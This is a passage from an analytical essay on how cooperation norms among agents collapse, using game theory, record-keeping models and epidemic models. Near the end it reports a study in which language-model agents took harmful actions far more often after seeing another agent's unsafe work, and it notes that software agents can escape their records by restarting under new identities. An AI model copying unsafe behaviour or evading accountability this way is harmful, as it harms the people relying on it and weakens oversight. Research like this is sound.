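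A common cause might also raise or lower every agent's chance of error instead of making them all fail at once. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) finds that in this case, too, the chance of a majority failing levels off above zero as models are added. With a 10% error rate and the correlation of 0.78 that Chen estimated for such hidden influences on the mathematics test, its formula gives a majority failure about once in 14 rounds. The simpler formula, with the ordinary correlation of 0.53 from the same test, gives a similar result of about once in 19.

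This evidence comes from exam answers, forecasts and ratings, and mistaken defections may be less correlated. How correlated they are probably depends largely on whether agents face the same situation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates. After subtracting a model's average error on a question, it found that the remaining errors in that model's repeated answers were practically unrelated. But different models' average errors had a correlation of about 0.65 across questions, even with extreme cases discounted. The models' errors were correlated mostly because the same questions misled them, not because they failed at the same moments. By analogy, an ambiguous rule sent to every agent could make them all defect at once, while agents dealing with separate problems might err almost independently.

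Mixing models from different companies may help only a little. Chen found slightly lower correlations between models from different companies than between models from the same company. But in the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies had more closely related errors than two weak models from the same company.

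### Norms that fall and return

The waiting-time examples had two strategies, but adding a third can change what happens after a norm collapses. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studied a finite population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent always defected, always cooperated, or played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. Successful strategies spread, and random mutations occasionally introduced the others. The population cycled from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection.

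Tit-for-tat can take over from defection because its players do well with one another and lose little to defectors. Once everyone cooperates, nobody needs to retaliate, so unconditional cooperators do at least as well and can replace the retaliators, which leaves the population open to exploitation. With the earlier payoffs and a 0.75 chance of meeting again, a lone defector gets an average of 2 from each tit-for-tat player and 8 from each unconditional cooperator, while cooperators get 4 from one another. A defector therefore does better than the others when fewer than two thirds of the population retaliate. The cooperation rate doesn't reveal this loss of resilience, because it stays at 100% until a defector arrives.

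Imhof and colleagues found that the population can spend almost all of the cycle playing tit-for-tat, even though constant defection is the only one of the three strategies that a single agent always does worse by abandoning. Cooperation can therefore collapse repeatedly and still be high on average. Simulations in *Cooperation under Indirect Reciprocity and Imitative Trust* also produced endless cycles, with average payoffs swinging between zero and their maximum.

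Some randomness can increase cooperation. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 2,500 agents who could signal an intention to cooperate before acting. On networks where each agent had four neighbours on average, runs without random strategy changes mostly ended in full cooperation or full defection. Random changes in about 0.1% of updates produced the most cooperation, because they broke up entrenched groups of defectors and let clusters of cooperators form again. More frequent changes reduced cooperation. When any agent could interact with any other, cooperation failed without random changes and barely improved with them.

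Recovery also depends on which strategies errors produce. Many models assume that a mutation is equally likely to lead to any strategy. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) tried other plausible mutation patterns in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found less cooperation. If errors seldom turn defectors into retaliators, a collapsed norm may take a very long time to return.

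In models where errors never stop and can produce every strategy, no collapse is final, so the share of time a group spends under the norm is more informative than whether the norm ever collapses. In the group of ten described earlier, that share is 99.9% when the threshold is a third and less than 0.1% when it is two thirds. A group that needs 110,000 rounds to start cooperating again has collapsed for most practical purposes. A collapse that empties a lake is permanent, however, because later errors cannot refill it.

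## Turnover and permanent defectors in communities that keep records

Members of large groups often deal with strangers. If they know nothing about a stranger's past, they cannot withhold cooperation from cheats alone, and a single defection can bring down the whole norm. A record, meaning whatever others can see of an agent's past conduct, lets members respond to each agent individually. But records contain errors, and newcomers have no record. The amount of disruption a community with records can withstand therefore depends on how often the records are wrong, how long members stay and how many never cooperate.

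### One defection among strangers

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a group can cooperate even if each member knows only its own experience. Members cooperate until a partner defects against them, then defect against everyone. This is called contagious punishment because each victim defects against innocent partners, who then do the same.

The defection spreads fast in a group of 100 that pairs up at random. If each round adds the average number of new defectors, one defector becomes two after one round, four after two, about half the group after six and nearly everyone after nine. A group of 1,000 takes only about four rounds longer.

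The threat of this breakdown deters cheating. With *g* = 1, a cheat in the group of 100 who keeps defecting earns about 12.7 in total before everyone else defects too, and nothing afterwards. A cooperator in an intact group earns 1 per round, so anyone who expects to stay for more than 13 rounds earns more by cooperating.

Victims must also be willing to defect against later partners. They may prefer to keep cooperating, because most partners still cooperate early in the breakdown and continued cooperation can delay the collapse. Kandori's version therefore works only for some payoffs. It is also fragile, because members cannot tell a mistake from the start of a collapse. Kandori warned of this fragility in a passage that Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) quote in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, and suggested that it may explain why such norms are rare.

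In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), Ellison softened the punishment. Members watch a public random signal, such as a lottery draw, and on occasional draws they all return to cooperation at once. According to the course notes *Lecture 16* (2023), the signal makes cooperation possible for any *g* and *l*, sufficiently patient members can cooperate without it, and the norm survives small random errors.

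The larger the group, the rarer each member's errors must be. Suppose each member errs once in 10,000 rounds and an amnesty comes every 50 rounds on average. In a group of 100, somebody errs about once in 100 rounds, and the group is free of contagion about two thirds of the time. In a group of 1,000, somebody errs about once in ten rounds, and the group is free of contagion only about a sixth of the time. Cheating is also harder to deter in the larger group, because a breakdown is coming soon anyway.

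An amnesty does not help against a permanent defector, who restarts the contagion as soon as everyone else has returned to cooperation. Ellison acknowledged that a single member who always defects would make these strategies fail, and that it is implausible to assume a large population has no such member.

### A community with imperfect records

In the model by Clark and colleagues, agents meet in random pairs and see only how many defections a partner has on record. After every round an agent stays with probability γ, so it stays for 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average, and newcomers with clean records replace those who leave. Each defection adds one to the count, and cooperation adds one by error with probability ε. A record is good if it shows fewer than *K* defections, and two partners cooperate only if both have good records.

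Let μₖ be the share of agents with *k* recorded defections and *C* the total share with good records. In the next round, the shares are

μ₀′ = 1 − γ + γ(1 − ε)*C*μ₀

μₖ′ = γ[1 − (1 − ε)*C*]μₖ₋₁ + γ(1 − ε)*C*μₖ, for *k* from 1 to *K* − 1.

The term 1 − γ is the inflow of newcomers. An agent with a good record keeps the same count if it stays in the community, its partner also has a good record and no error occurs.

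When one recorded defection is enough to lose a good record, *K* is 1 and *C* equals μ₀. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, a steady state must satisfy

*C* = 0.2 + 0.784*C*².

The solutions are 0.248 and 1.027, and a share cannot exceed 1, so only about 25% of agents have good records in the long run. If everyone starts with a clean record, the share in successive rounds is 100%, 98%, 96%, 92%, 87%, 79%, 69%, 57%, 45%, 36% and 30%. The share falls further than errors alone would cause because an agent who meets someone with a bad record defects, as the rule requires, and gets a bad record for it. Punishment spreads this way here too, and only the newcomers keep it from reaching everyone.

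With *K* = 2 there are three steady states, in which 98.6%, 91.8% and 64.7% of agents have good records. Clark and colleagues proved that a population settles in the highest state if it starts with better records than in that state, and in the lowest if it starts with worse records than in that one. The middle state can be interpreted as a tipping threshold, because under the equations a population on either side of it moves away from it.

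That threshold is not far below the highest state. According to the update equations, a population in which 98.6% of agents have good records recovers if 9% of those records suddenly turn bad, but not if 10% do. The 9% loss leaves 89.7% of agents with good records, which is below the middle state, but the population still recovers because most of the remaining good records are completely clean.

The 10% loss is hard to recognise as fatal. The share of good records drops to 88.7%, climbs back to 91.1% over the next seven rounds, and then declines to 64.7%. The decline takes several dozen rounds to pass 85%, although an agent stays for only five rounds on average.

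A permanent rise in the error rate can also destroy the cooperative state. Let *b* be the chance that an agent with a good record stays long enough to get another defection on it. Then *C* = 1 − *b*² when *K* is 2, and with γ = 0.8 the steady states satisfy

1 − ε = (0.8 − *b*) / [0.8(1 − *b*)²(1 + *b*)].

The highest state exists only while the error rate ε is at most 2.34%, where *b* is 0.2 and 96% of agents have good records. With slightly more errors, the share of agents with good records falls to 64%. An error rate of 2% is close to the limit, even though 98.6% of agents still have good records at that rate.

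Eliminating the errors afterwards raises cooperation only from 64% to 75%, because agents with bad records keep spoiling the records of the agents they meet. The fall therefore counts as a collapse. Wiping every record clean once would return the population to its most cooperative state, provided the error rate was below the limit again.

### How long members should stay

Turnover helps this community because newcomers start with clean records. If agents stayed forever and *K* never changed, errors would eventually give almost everyone a bad record. The table is calculated from the steady-state conditions of Clark and colleagues. The second and third columns assume *K* = 2 and an error rate of 2%. The last two columns give the highest error rate at which the cooperative state still exists.

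| Average stay | Agents with good records | Largest gain *g* that the rule deters | Error limit, *K* = 2 | Error limit, *K* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 99.96% | 0.02 | No sudden collapse | No sudden collapse |
| 5 rounds | 98.6% (64.7% after a collapse) | 0.41 | 2.3% | No sudden collapse |
| 10 rounds | 24% | 0.23 | 0.35% | 2.2% |
| 20 rounds | 11% | 0.11 | 0.07% | 0.6% |

Raising the average stay from 5 to 10 rounds reduces the share of good records from 98.6% to 24%. A community whose members start staying longer could therefore lose its norm without any increase in errors or cheating, unless it also becomes more tolerant.

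The third column shows why fast turnover is not a solution either. Agents who stay for only two rounds nearly all have good records, but they usually leave before a bad record can hurt them, so the rule deters cheating only if the gain from cheating is tiny.

More tolerance has the same drawback, so the right level depends on how long agents stay. If they stay for ten rounds on average, raising *K* from 2 to 3 restores good records to 99% of them, and the rule deters cheating for gains of up to 0.28. If they stay for five rounds, the same change cuts the largest gain it can deter from 0.41 to 0.02, because an agent with a clean record risks little by cheating.

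Even with the best choice of *K*, the rule suits only some dilemmas. Clark and colleagues proved that when agents stay for a long time and errors are rare, it can sustain cooperation if

*g* < *l*/(1 + *l*)

and cannot if *g* is larger. Two temptations lead to this condition. The first is a newcomer's temptation to cheat a cooperative partner. One more recorded defection costs the newcomer at most *C* over the rest of its stay, so *g* must be below *C*.

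The second is the temptation to be too generous. An agent one defection away from a bad record might cooperate with a partner whose record is already bad, just to protect its own. If agents did this, a bad record would no longer bring punishment. A good record is worth about *C*/(1 − *C*) to such an agent, and the loss *l* from cooperating with a defector must be larger than that, so *C* must be below *l*/(1 + *l*). This bound is the highest share of good records that the rule can sustain in this limit, or 71% when *l* = 2.5. Both requirements can hold only if *g* is smaller than *l*/(1 + *l*).

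The condition rules out every dilemma in which *g* is 1 or more, including the one with *g* = *l* = 1 used in the earlier examples. For the 98.6% state above, which is not in the limit, *l* must be at least 3.4.

The model also assumes that newcomers know the rule and follow it. If they instead defect until they learn it, each batch of newcomers is a shock to cooperation, as in the earlier calculation. Turnover can then repair a community's records but also reduce the share of members who follow the rule, and the net effect depends on how quickly newcomers learn.

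Adding permanent defectors to the equations shows that this community can absorb very few. Suppose that a fixed share of newcomers always defect. They have good records for their first two rounds, then spoil the records of others for as long as they stay. With *K* = 2, an average stay of five rounds and 2% errors, the cooperative state disappears once permanent defectors exceed about 0.6% of the population. The limit is 2.2% with 1% errors and 3.8% with none. Errors and defectors reduce the same safety margin, so a community that corrects its records can tolerate more defectors.

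Clark and colleagues simulated an invasion by replacing 5% of a more tolerant population with agents who stopped cooperating after one recorded defection. *K* was 5 in the original population, agents stayed for ten rounds on average and the error rate was 10%. Newcomers then adopted either rule in proportion to how many agents followed it and how much those agents earned. The invaders did better at first, but their records soon deteriorated, their earnings fell and they died out. The researchers did not repeat the invasion, so the simulation doesn't show how often the population could have withstood one.

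### When nobody knows how many members always defect

Permanent defectors are a greater threat when a group cannot single them out. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, studied anonymous groups, in which an agent's earnings depend only on its own action and on how many others take each action. The repeated prisoner's dilemma with unidentified partners is an example. They proved that if each member has even a small independent chance of being a permanent defector, cooperation almost disappears as the group grows, however patient the other members are.

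The key factor is uncertainty about the number of defectors. Suppose everyone knows that exactly ten of 1,000 members always defect. If an eleventh member starts defecting, the others can eventually notice that there is one too many and withdraw their cooperation, and this threat may deter the remaining members from defecting. Now suppose each member has a 1% chance of being a permanent defector. The average number is still ten, but nine or eleven are almost as likely, so the others cannot easily tell when an extra member is defecting.

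In that case, a member who copies the permanent defectors earns almost exactly as much as they do. Since defectors always earn more than cooperators in the same group, cooperating can be worthwhile only if hardly anyone does it. Better monitoring doesn't change this. Even if members see every action, they can punish defection only by cooperating less with everyone, and they cannot do that every time the number of defectors happens to be slightly high.

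Their earlier working paper gives a formula for an upper limit on the average payoff of members who are not permanent defectors. With *g* = *l* = 1 and a 1% chance that each member is a permanent defector, the limit is about 0.74 in a group of 100, 0.25 in a group of 1,000 and 0.08 in a group of 10,000, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Actual cooperation could be lower than these limits imply.

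The theorem doesn't apply if the number of defectors is predictable in some unusual way. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that if everyone knew the number was even, one more defector would make it odd and so be detectable. But in a large group, it is natural to assume that each person's chance of being a defector is independent of everyone else's, which makes the number unpredictable.

Large communities can reduce the risk from permanent defectors by splitting into smaller groups. In the working paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky calculated the best size for a group that relies on contagious punishment, assuming that larger groups offer proportionally more opportunities to trade. It is about one divided by the chance that a member always defects, or 100 members if that chance is 1%. At that size, only about 37% of groups contain no permanent defector, and cooperation eventually breaks down in the rest.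 More forgiving strategies might allow groups about twice as large when *g* = *l* = 1, although the researchers did not prove that such strategies exist.

### Punishing the defector alone

Cooperation is more likely to survive if members can recognise one another. Two partners who meet repeatedly can then treat their relationship as a separate game, so that a defection ends cooperation only between those two. A permanent defector then damages its own relationships but not those between other members.

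*Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) extends the theorem to groups whose members can tell who did what. Even then, cooperation fails in a large group if permanent defectors always earn more than the group's average. It can survive if the group can push a defector's earnings below the average without hurting everyone else as much.

When members contribute work to a public project and reward one another with money for doing so, a member who neither works nor pays still benefits from the project. If each payment carries a small charge, that member always earns more than the average, so voluntary rewards fail in a large group. Fines on non-contributors can work because they reduce only those members' earnings. Rewards can also work if a single reliable outsider with enough money pays for them, since members then don't depend on one another to pay.

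Targeted punishment is weaker when bystanders benefit from cooperation. Suppose that each time one member helps another, the helper loses 1 unit of payoff and the partner gains 3. Members can deter a defector by refusing to help it, provided nobody else benefits from the help. But if every bystander also gains from each act of help, the defector still benefits when other members help each other. Once each bystander gains more than 1, cooperation fails in large groups, even though members know who the defectors are.

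Members also have to learn soon enough who the defectors are. The working paper shows that in a large group without communication, recognising partners does not help if members expect to play far fewer rounds than the square root of the group's size, which is 1,000 for a million members. If partners can talk before they act, cooperation is possible once members expect to play far more rounds than the logarithm of the group's size, which is about 14 for a million. The simplest method is to share blacklists of members who have defected against a cooperator. These figures are not exact numbers of rounds, but they show how much faster the requirement grows with group size when members cannot communicate.

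### How permanent defectors can help

Heller and Mohlin (2018) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion in *Observations on Cooperation*, that a few permanent defectors can help sustain cooperation. In their model, each agent sees a random sample of its partner's past actions. A small share of agents follow various fixed strategies, which can include permanent defection.

Permanent defectors give other agents a reason to act on a partner's record. If everyone normally cooperated, a past defection could be a meaningless slip, and punishing it would bring no benefit. When some agents defect habitually, a past defection suggests that the partner may defect again. If *g* is smaller than *l*, defecting brings a larger advantage against a defector than against a cooperator, so agents are willing to defect against a partner they suspect and to cooperate with everyone else.

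Heller and Mohlin proved that cooperation is then stable as long as agents see at least two of a partner's past actions. Ordinary agents all cooperate if they see no defections and all defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, only some defect.

This partial tolerance keeps punishment from spreading. If each agent sees *k* past actions, each defection turns up in about *k* later samples. With two observations and no tolerance, every defection would provoke about two more, and the norm would unravel. The share of agents who punish a single defection must therefore be below 1/*k*, but it cannot be zero, or occasional cheating would be free. The researchers' formula for this share is

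*q* = [*l*·*P* + *g*(1 − *P*)] / [*k*(1 + *l*)],

where *P* is the chance that a partner with one observed defection defects again. With *g* = 1, *l* = 3, *k* = 2 and *P* = 0.5, a quarter of agents punish, and each defection provokes about half a further defection on average.

If *g* is larger than *l*, the same information undermines cooperation. Agents then gain most by cheating the partners most likely to cooperate, so they prefer to exploit those with good histories. Agents who always defect do better than the rest, and the only stable outcome is that everyone defects.

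The two sets of results are compatible because they assume different information and different populations. Sugaya and Wolitzky's anonymous agents know nothing about their partners, while Heller and Mohlin's agents see some of a partner's past and can treat the partner differently if it looks suspicious. Heller and Mohlin also assume an infinite population of extremely patient agents, and study what happens as the share of committed agents shrinks towards zero. Their result shows that a very small share can be useful, but it doesn't show that cooperation survives any particular number of defectors.

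Differences in assumptions also explain why Heller and Mohlin require only that *g* be less than *l*, while Clark and colleagues need *g* to be less than *l*/(1 + *l*). For example, *g* = 1 and *l* = 3 satisfy only the first condition. In the model by Clark and colleagues, agents eventually leave, errors accumulate in their records, and each agent must strictly prefer to follow the rule. In Heller and Mohlin's model, agents who see one defection are indifferent between punishing it and ignoring it. This indifference makes cooperation possible in more dilemmas, but the population must maintain the right mix of strict and lenient agents. Heller and Mohlin found that the mix corrects itself, because whichever type becomes too common earns less than the other.

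Cooperation also depends on what the records contain. Heller and Mohlin found that if observers learn only that an encounter went badly, and not who was to blame, cooperation survives only when *g* is less than (1 + *l*)/2. Victims then get a bad reputation along with cheats, and punishment can spread through them. If observers see only how a partner treated cooperators, cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma, because agents can punish defectors without damaging their own reputations. In Clark and colleagues' model, justified punishment counts against the punisher, which is the main reason good records disappear so quickly when *K* is 1.

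### Newcomers who may be old cheats

All these records work only if agents cannot escape them. In the model by Clark and colleagues, newcomers have the best prospects because their records are clean. An agent would therefore cheat, leave and return under a new name if it could.

Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in 2001, with online marketplaces in mind. Wolitzky explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) that if new identities are free, no punishment can leave a cheat worse off than a newcomer. The community must therefore make life as a newcomer unattractive. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers always cooperate, while established members sometimes defect against them. Cheats then gain little by starting again, but honest newcomers are worse off too. If mistakes sometimes happen, this limits members' average payoff, however patient they are.

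Distrusting newcomers reduces a community's earnings more when membership changes quickly. Suppose that newcomers face dues in their first round and that *g* = *l* = 1. A newcomer that is cheated earns −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If members stay for five rounds on average, a cheat who gains 1 today has an 80% chance of still being there to face dues tomorrow. To cancel the gain, established members must defect against a newcomer with a probability of 1/(0.8 × 2), or 62.5%. Each such defection reduces the pair's total earnings by 1, and a fifth of the population is new in every round, so total earnings are 12.5% lower than under full cooperation. If members stay for 100 rounds on average, the reduction is about 0.5%.

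Software agents make the problem worse because an operator can restart or copy one with almost no effort or expense. A restarted agent with a new identifier looks like an honest newcomer, so a record attached to the identifier offers little protection. Attaching the record to something difficult or expensive to replace, such as the operator's account or a deposit, would restore the threat of punishment and reduce the need for dues.

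When many copies share a record, the community has to judge their operator by the rate of defections instead of the total. If 100 copies each cooperate but have a 2% error rate, their shared record gains about two false defections per round. With a fixed limit of two, all 100 would lose their good record almost immediately.

Copies also change what uncertainty about the number of defectors means. If defectors always came in blocks of 100 identical copies, one extra defector would stand out, and Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem would not apply to individual agents. But an operator who can switch all 100 copies at once is in effect one large player. Whether its switch would be noticed depends on how many independent operators there are and how predictable their behaviour is, so counting agents could give a misleading picture of the group's size and anonymity.

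## Models that treat defection as an infection

A defector can also do damage by leading agents who see it defect to do the same. If others copy them, one violation can spread through a population much as a disease does. In the simplest epidemic model of this spread, how much the frequency of planted defections matters depends on whether each defecting agent leads more or fewer than one other agent to defect.

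### The basic model

Epidemiologists use the susceptible-infected-susceptible model for diseases that people can catch repeatedly. Here, susceptible agents cooperate and infected agents defect. Let *x* be the share of agents who defect in a large population that mixes at random. While defectors are rare, each one leads cooperators to defect at a rate β per round. Each defector also returns to cooperation at a rate ρ, whatever the others do. (In the earlier section on errors, ρ stood for a correlation.) The share of defectors then changes at the rate

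d*x*/d*t* = β*x*(1 − *x*) − ρ*x*.

A defector keeps defecting for 1/ρ rounds on average, so while defectors are rare it leads β/ρ others to defect. The ratio β/ρ is the reproduction number, *R*. Defection dies out if *R* is at most 1; otherwise, the share of defectors settles at 1 − ρ/β.

Suppose β is 0.3 and ρ is 0.2. Each defector then defects for five rounds on average and *R* is 1.5, so the lasting share of defectors is 1 − 0.2/0.3, or one third. With a third of the agents it could influence already defecting, each defector converts only one new agent on average before it returns to cooperation.

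This model has no tipping threshold. When *R* is below 1, cooperation returns even if everyone starts by defecting. When *R* is above 1, even a tiny share of defectors tends to grow. A single initial defector can cause a partial collapse that continues after that agent has gone back to cooperating.

### How much the frequency of planted defections matters

When *R* is below 1, a planted defection leads to *R* further cases on average, those lead to *R*² more, and so on. The total, including the first, is

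1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

At *R* = 0.8, each planted defection accounts for five cases in total, including itself. Harm therefore grows in proportion to how often defections are planted, as long as defectors remain rare. If each case lasts five rounds, planting one defection every ten rounds keeps an average of 2.5 agents defecting, and planting one every round raises the average to 25.

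Copying also slows recovery by the same factor. At *R* = 0.8, a small group of defectors takes about 17 rounds to shrink by half, compared with about 3.5 rounds without copying.

When *R* is above 1, the frequency of seeding mainly affects when an outbreak starts. A seed can fail because it may return to cooperation before anyone copies it. In this model, a single seed dies out with probability 1/*R*, or two thirds at *R* = 1.5, so it takes three attempts on average to start an outbreak. The average wait is about 30 rounds if a seed is planted every 10 rounds, and about 3,000 if one is planted every 1,000. In both cases, a third of the population ends up defecting.

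Agents can also start to defect without following another agent's example. Hill, Rand and colleagues (2010) added spontaneous cases to the model in *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks*. The table gives the long-run share of defectors, calculated from their equation with a return rate of 0.2.

| Rate at which cooperators defect unprompted, per round | No copying | *R* = 0.5 | *R* = 0.8 | *R* = 1.5 |
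|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.25% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 34% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 8.4% | 14% | 39% |

Making spontaneous defection 100 times as frequent raises the share of defectors more than 50-fold at *R* = 0.8, but by only about a sixth at *R* = 1.5. Reducing copying or speeding up the return to cooperation would protect the population at *R* = 1.5 far more than preventing spontaneous defection.

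A behaviour can become common even if its reproduction number, *R*, is below 1. Hill and colleagues applied their model to obesity in a long-running health study and estimated *R* at about 0.35. They predicted that 42% of people would eventually be obese, mostly through cases that did not depend on social contacts.

Studies of cheating and fraud have found values below 1. Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008), in *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, surveyed 2,060 graduates of three US military academies. They estimated that one additional cheater led 0.61 to 0.75 other students to cheat. The formula above gives a total of about 2.6 to 3.9 cases, which they regard as a long-run upper bound. Small errors in the estimate change the total a great deal when the value is this close to 1. The statistical uncertainty around the higher estimate alone gives a range of 2.6 to about 8 cases.

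Misconduct also spreads among financial advisers. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) used company mergers to separate the influence of colleagues from people's tendency to choose similar colleagues. Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if a merger brought them colleagues with a history of it. *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018), a summary of that research, puts the effect at 0.59 additional cases per case. Each original case therefore leads to a total of about 1.6 cases, including itself, if the figure already covers later rounds of copying, and about 2.4 if it does not.

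If these estimates are right, copying alone would not sustain an outbreak in either setting, but preventing one case would also prevent some others. Carrell and colleagues also found less cheating at the two academies where students were more likely to report suspected cheats. Reporting may discourage copying or stop cheats sooner, but a comparison of three academies cannot establish that it caused the difference.

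### How networks change the threshold

So far, any two agents were equally likely to influence each other. In a network, *R* depends on who is linked to whom. If defection passes along each link at a rate *b*, a common approximation is

*R* = λ₁*b*/ρ,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. If every agent has *k* contacts, λ₁ is simply *k*.

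Highly connected agents can make λ₁ much larger than the average number of contacts. In a ring, each agent has two contacts and λ₁ is 2. If one hub is linked to 100 agents who have no other links, the average is slightly below two, but λ₁ is 10. By this approximation, defection can persist around the hub even if it spreads along each link at only a fifth of the rate needed in the ring. The hub leads several agents to defect, and after it returns to cooperation, any of them can lead it to defect again. If the hub were removed, defection could not spread, because the other agents would have nobody to copy.

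According to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014), the formula may underestimate the true threshold but never overestimates it, and the true threshold is always above zero in a finite network. But *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (2013) shows that the threshold can shrink towards zero as a network grows, if the number of contacts varies widely between agents. In a large enough network of this kind, even a behaviour that agents rarely copy could persist.

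*Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) finds that if agents become immune after recovering, the epidemic threshold stays above zero in some large networks where it would otherwise fall to zero. An agent that learns to resist bad examples after following one therefore protects the network more than an agent that only returns to cooperation.

Adding links does not necessarily help defection spread. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) modelled a false claim passing between language-model agents in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. In their model, *R* rises with the number of links if each link carries a fixed amount of influence, but stays the same if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts. A cap on total messages per agent could therefore limit contagion as a network becomes denser.

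Cutting links makes it harder for agents to check one another's answers. Suppose that each agent is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote among its own answer and those of its contacts. Niu and colleagues calculate that an agent needs 16 contacts to be right 90% of the time if errors are independent. A network with that many links per agent can keep *R* below 1 in only some of their examples. Correlated errors would make the extra links less useful.

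Small populations have no sharp boundary at *R* = 1, since sizeable outbreaks can occur below it and often fail to occur above it. In simulations with 32 agents, Niu and colleagues counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents adopted the claim. This happened in 4.6% of runs at *R* = 0.64 and in 19.6% at *R* = 1.20.

The researchers also tested six copies of a language model. When each agent had two, four or five contacts, an average of 0.67, 1.33 or 1.67 others, respectively, copied the first false claim. Although the last two averages are above 1, the claim never reached more than a third of the other agents on average. The agents followed stated rules about which sources to trust, and only some of them had sources weak enough to be overruled. Once those agents had adopted the claim, it could not spread further. Counting first copies can therefore lead to an overestimate of how far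 a behaviour will spread.

### When one exposure is not enough

In the basic model, a single example can be enough to make an agent defect. Agents may instead wait until several others have defected. To represent agents who need two examples at once, replace β*x*(1 − *x*) with β*x*²(1 − *x*):

d*x*/d*t* = β*x*²(1 − *x*) − ρ*x*.

With β = 1 and ρ = 0.2, defection dies out if fewer than about 28% of agents defect at the start. Above that level, it grows until about 72% defect. There is again a tipping threshold, so one planted defector in a large population has almost no effect.

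The spacing between shocks matters here too. Suppose each shock turns a fifth of the cooperators into defectors. The population recovers from one such shock, but a second within about 10 rounds takes it over the threshold. If the shocks continue indefinitely, they must be at least 21 rounds apart for the population to stay below the threshold.

Cooperation can collapse even under a low, steady rate of defection if that rate exceeds a critical value. If cooperators defect unprompted at a rate of 1.2% per round, an initially cooperative population settles with about 10% of agents defecting. At 1.4%, the share eventually rises to about 73%. Cutting the rate back to 1.2%, or even to zero, would not restore cooperation. In the basic model at *R* = 1.5, the same increase would have little effect.

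Real populations may fall between these two cases. *Co-Diffusion of Social Contagions* (2018) describes three classes of contagion identified by Dodds and Watts. The first spreads from any seed once *R* is high enough, and the second always needs a critical mass. The third needs a critical mass unless the behaviour is infectious enough.

The number of examples an agent needs before it copies a behavior can also depend on the behavior. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked language-model agents whether to share political posts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time for one post and at most 23% for the other three. Sharing a post is not defection, but the result suggests that one form of cheating could spread from a single example while another needs a critical mass, even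 among copies of the same model.

### An epidemic account of unsafe agents

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, applies the infection model to language-model agents that break safety rules. It distinguishes three processes. In mutation, an agent begins to act unsafely on its own. In contagion, another agent receives its work and continues in the same way. In recovery, an agent corrects itself or someone stops it.

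In the simplest version of their model, *R* is the number of agents that receive an unsafe agent's work before it stops, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the behaviour. *R* does not depend on the mutation rate, so making mutations rarer delays outbreaks but does not make them smaller once they begin. Even if an agent acts unsafely on its own in only one decision out of 10,000, there is a 63% chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 independent decisions.

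Wu and colleagues measured how four models behaved in 20 scenarios. The models took harmful actions in 0 to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95% of cases after exposure to another agent's unsafe work. They were also more likely to take a harmful action after this exposure than when asked to directly. An agent's good conduct when working alone is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave among agents that have already acted unsafely.

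If adoption were as common in a working system, *R* would exceed 1 once each unsafe agent's work reached more than about 2.5 other agents (at the low end of that range) or just over one (at the high end). But the researchers did not measure how many agents such work would reach, how quickly agents would recover or whether recipients would pass the behaviour on, and they did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak. Each model also attempted each scenario only once per condition, so a model that took no harmful actions in 20 normal tasks could still have a true rate of up to about 14%.

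### Where the analogy breaks down

A virus spreads whether or not its host benefits, but agents in a social dilemma may copy defection because it benefits them, and the size of that benefit depends on what others do. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (2018) points out that influence then reaches two steps through a network. An agent that imitates successful neighbours responds to their payoffs, which depend on their own neighbours. The infection model leaves out *g*, *l* and the chance of meeting again, so it cannot predict how a change in incentives would affect the norm unless someone measures how β and ρ change with those incentives.

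Cooperation can also be contagious. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) analysed an online game in which people could pay 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. In fixed networks, a cooperator's odds of switching to defection were about ten times as high when all neighbours had defected as when all had cooperated. A defector's odds of switching back were about twice as high when all neighbours had cooperated as when none had. In the basic model, neighbours have no effect on whether a defector switches back to cooperating.

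This difference can change the final outcome completely. Suppose that defectors return to cooperation only by copying cooperators, so that the return rate is ρ(1 − *x*). The equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = (β − ρ)*x*(1 − *x*).

With β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, defection spreads at first almost exactly as before, because nearly everyone is still cooperating. But it eventually spreads to everyone instead of stopping at one third. A good estimate of *R* early in an outbreak is therefore little help in predicting how much cooperation will be left.

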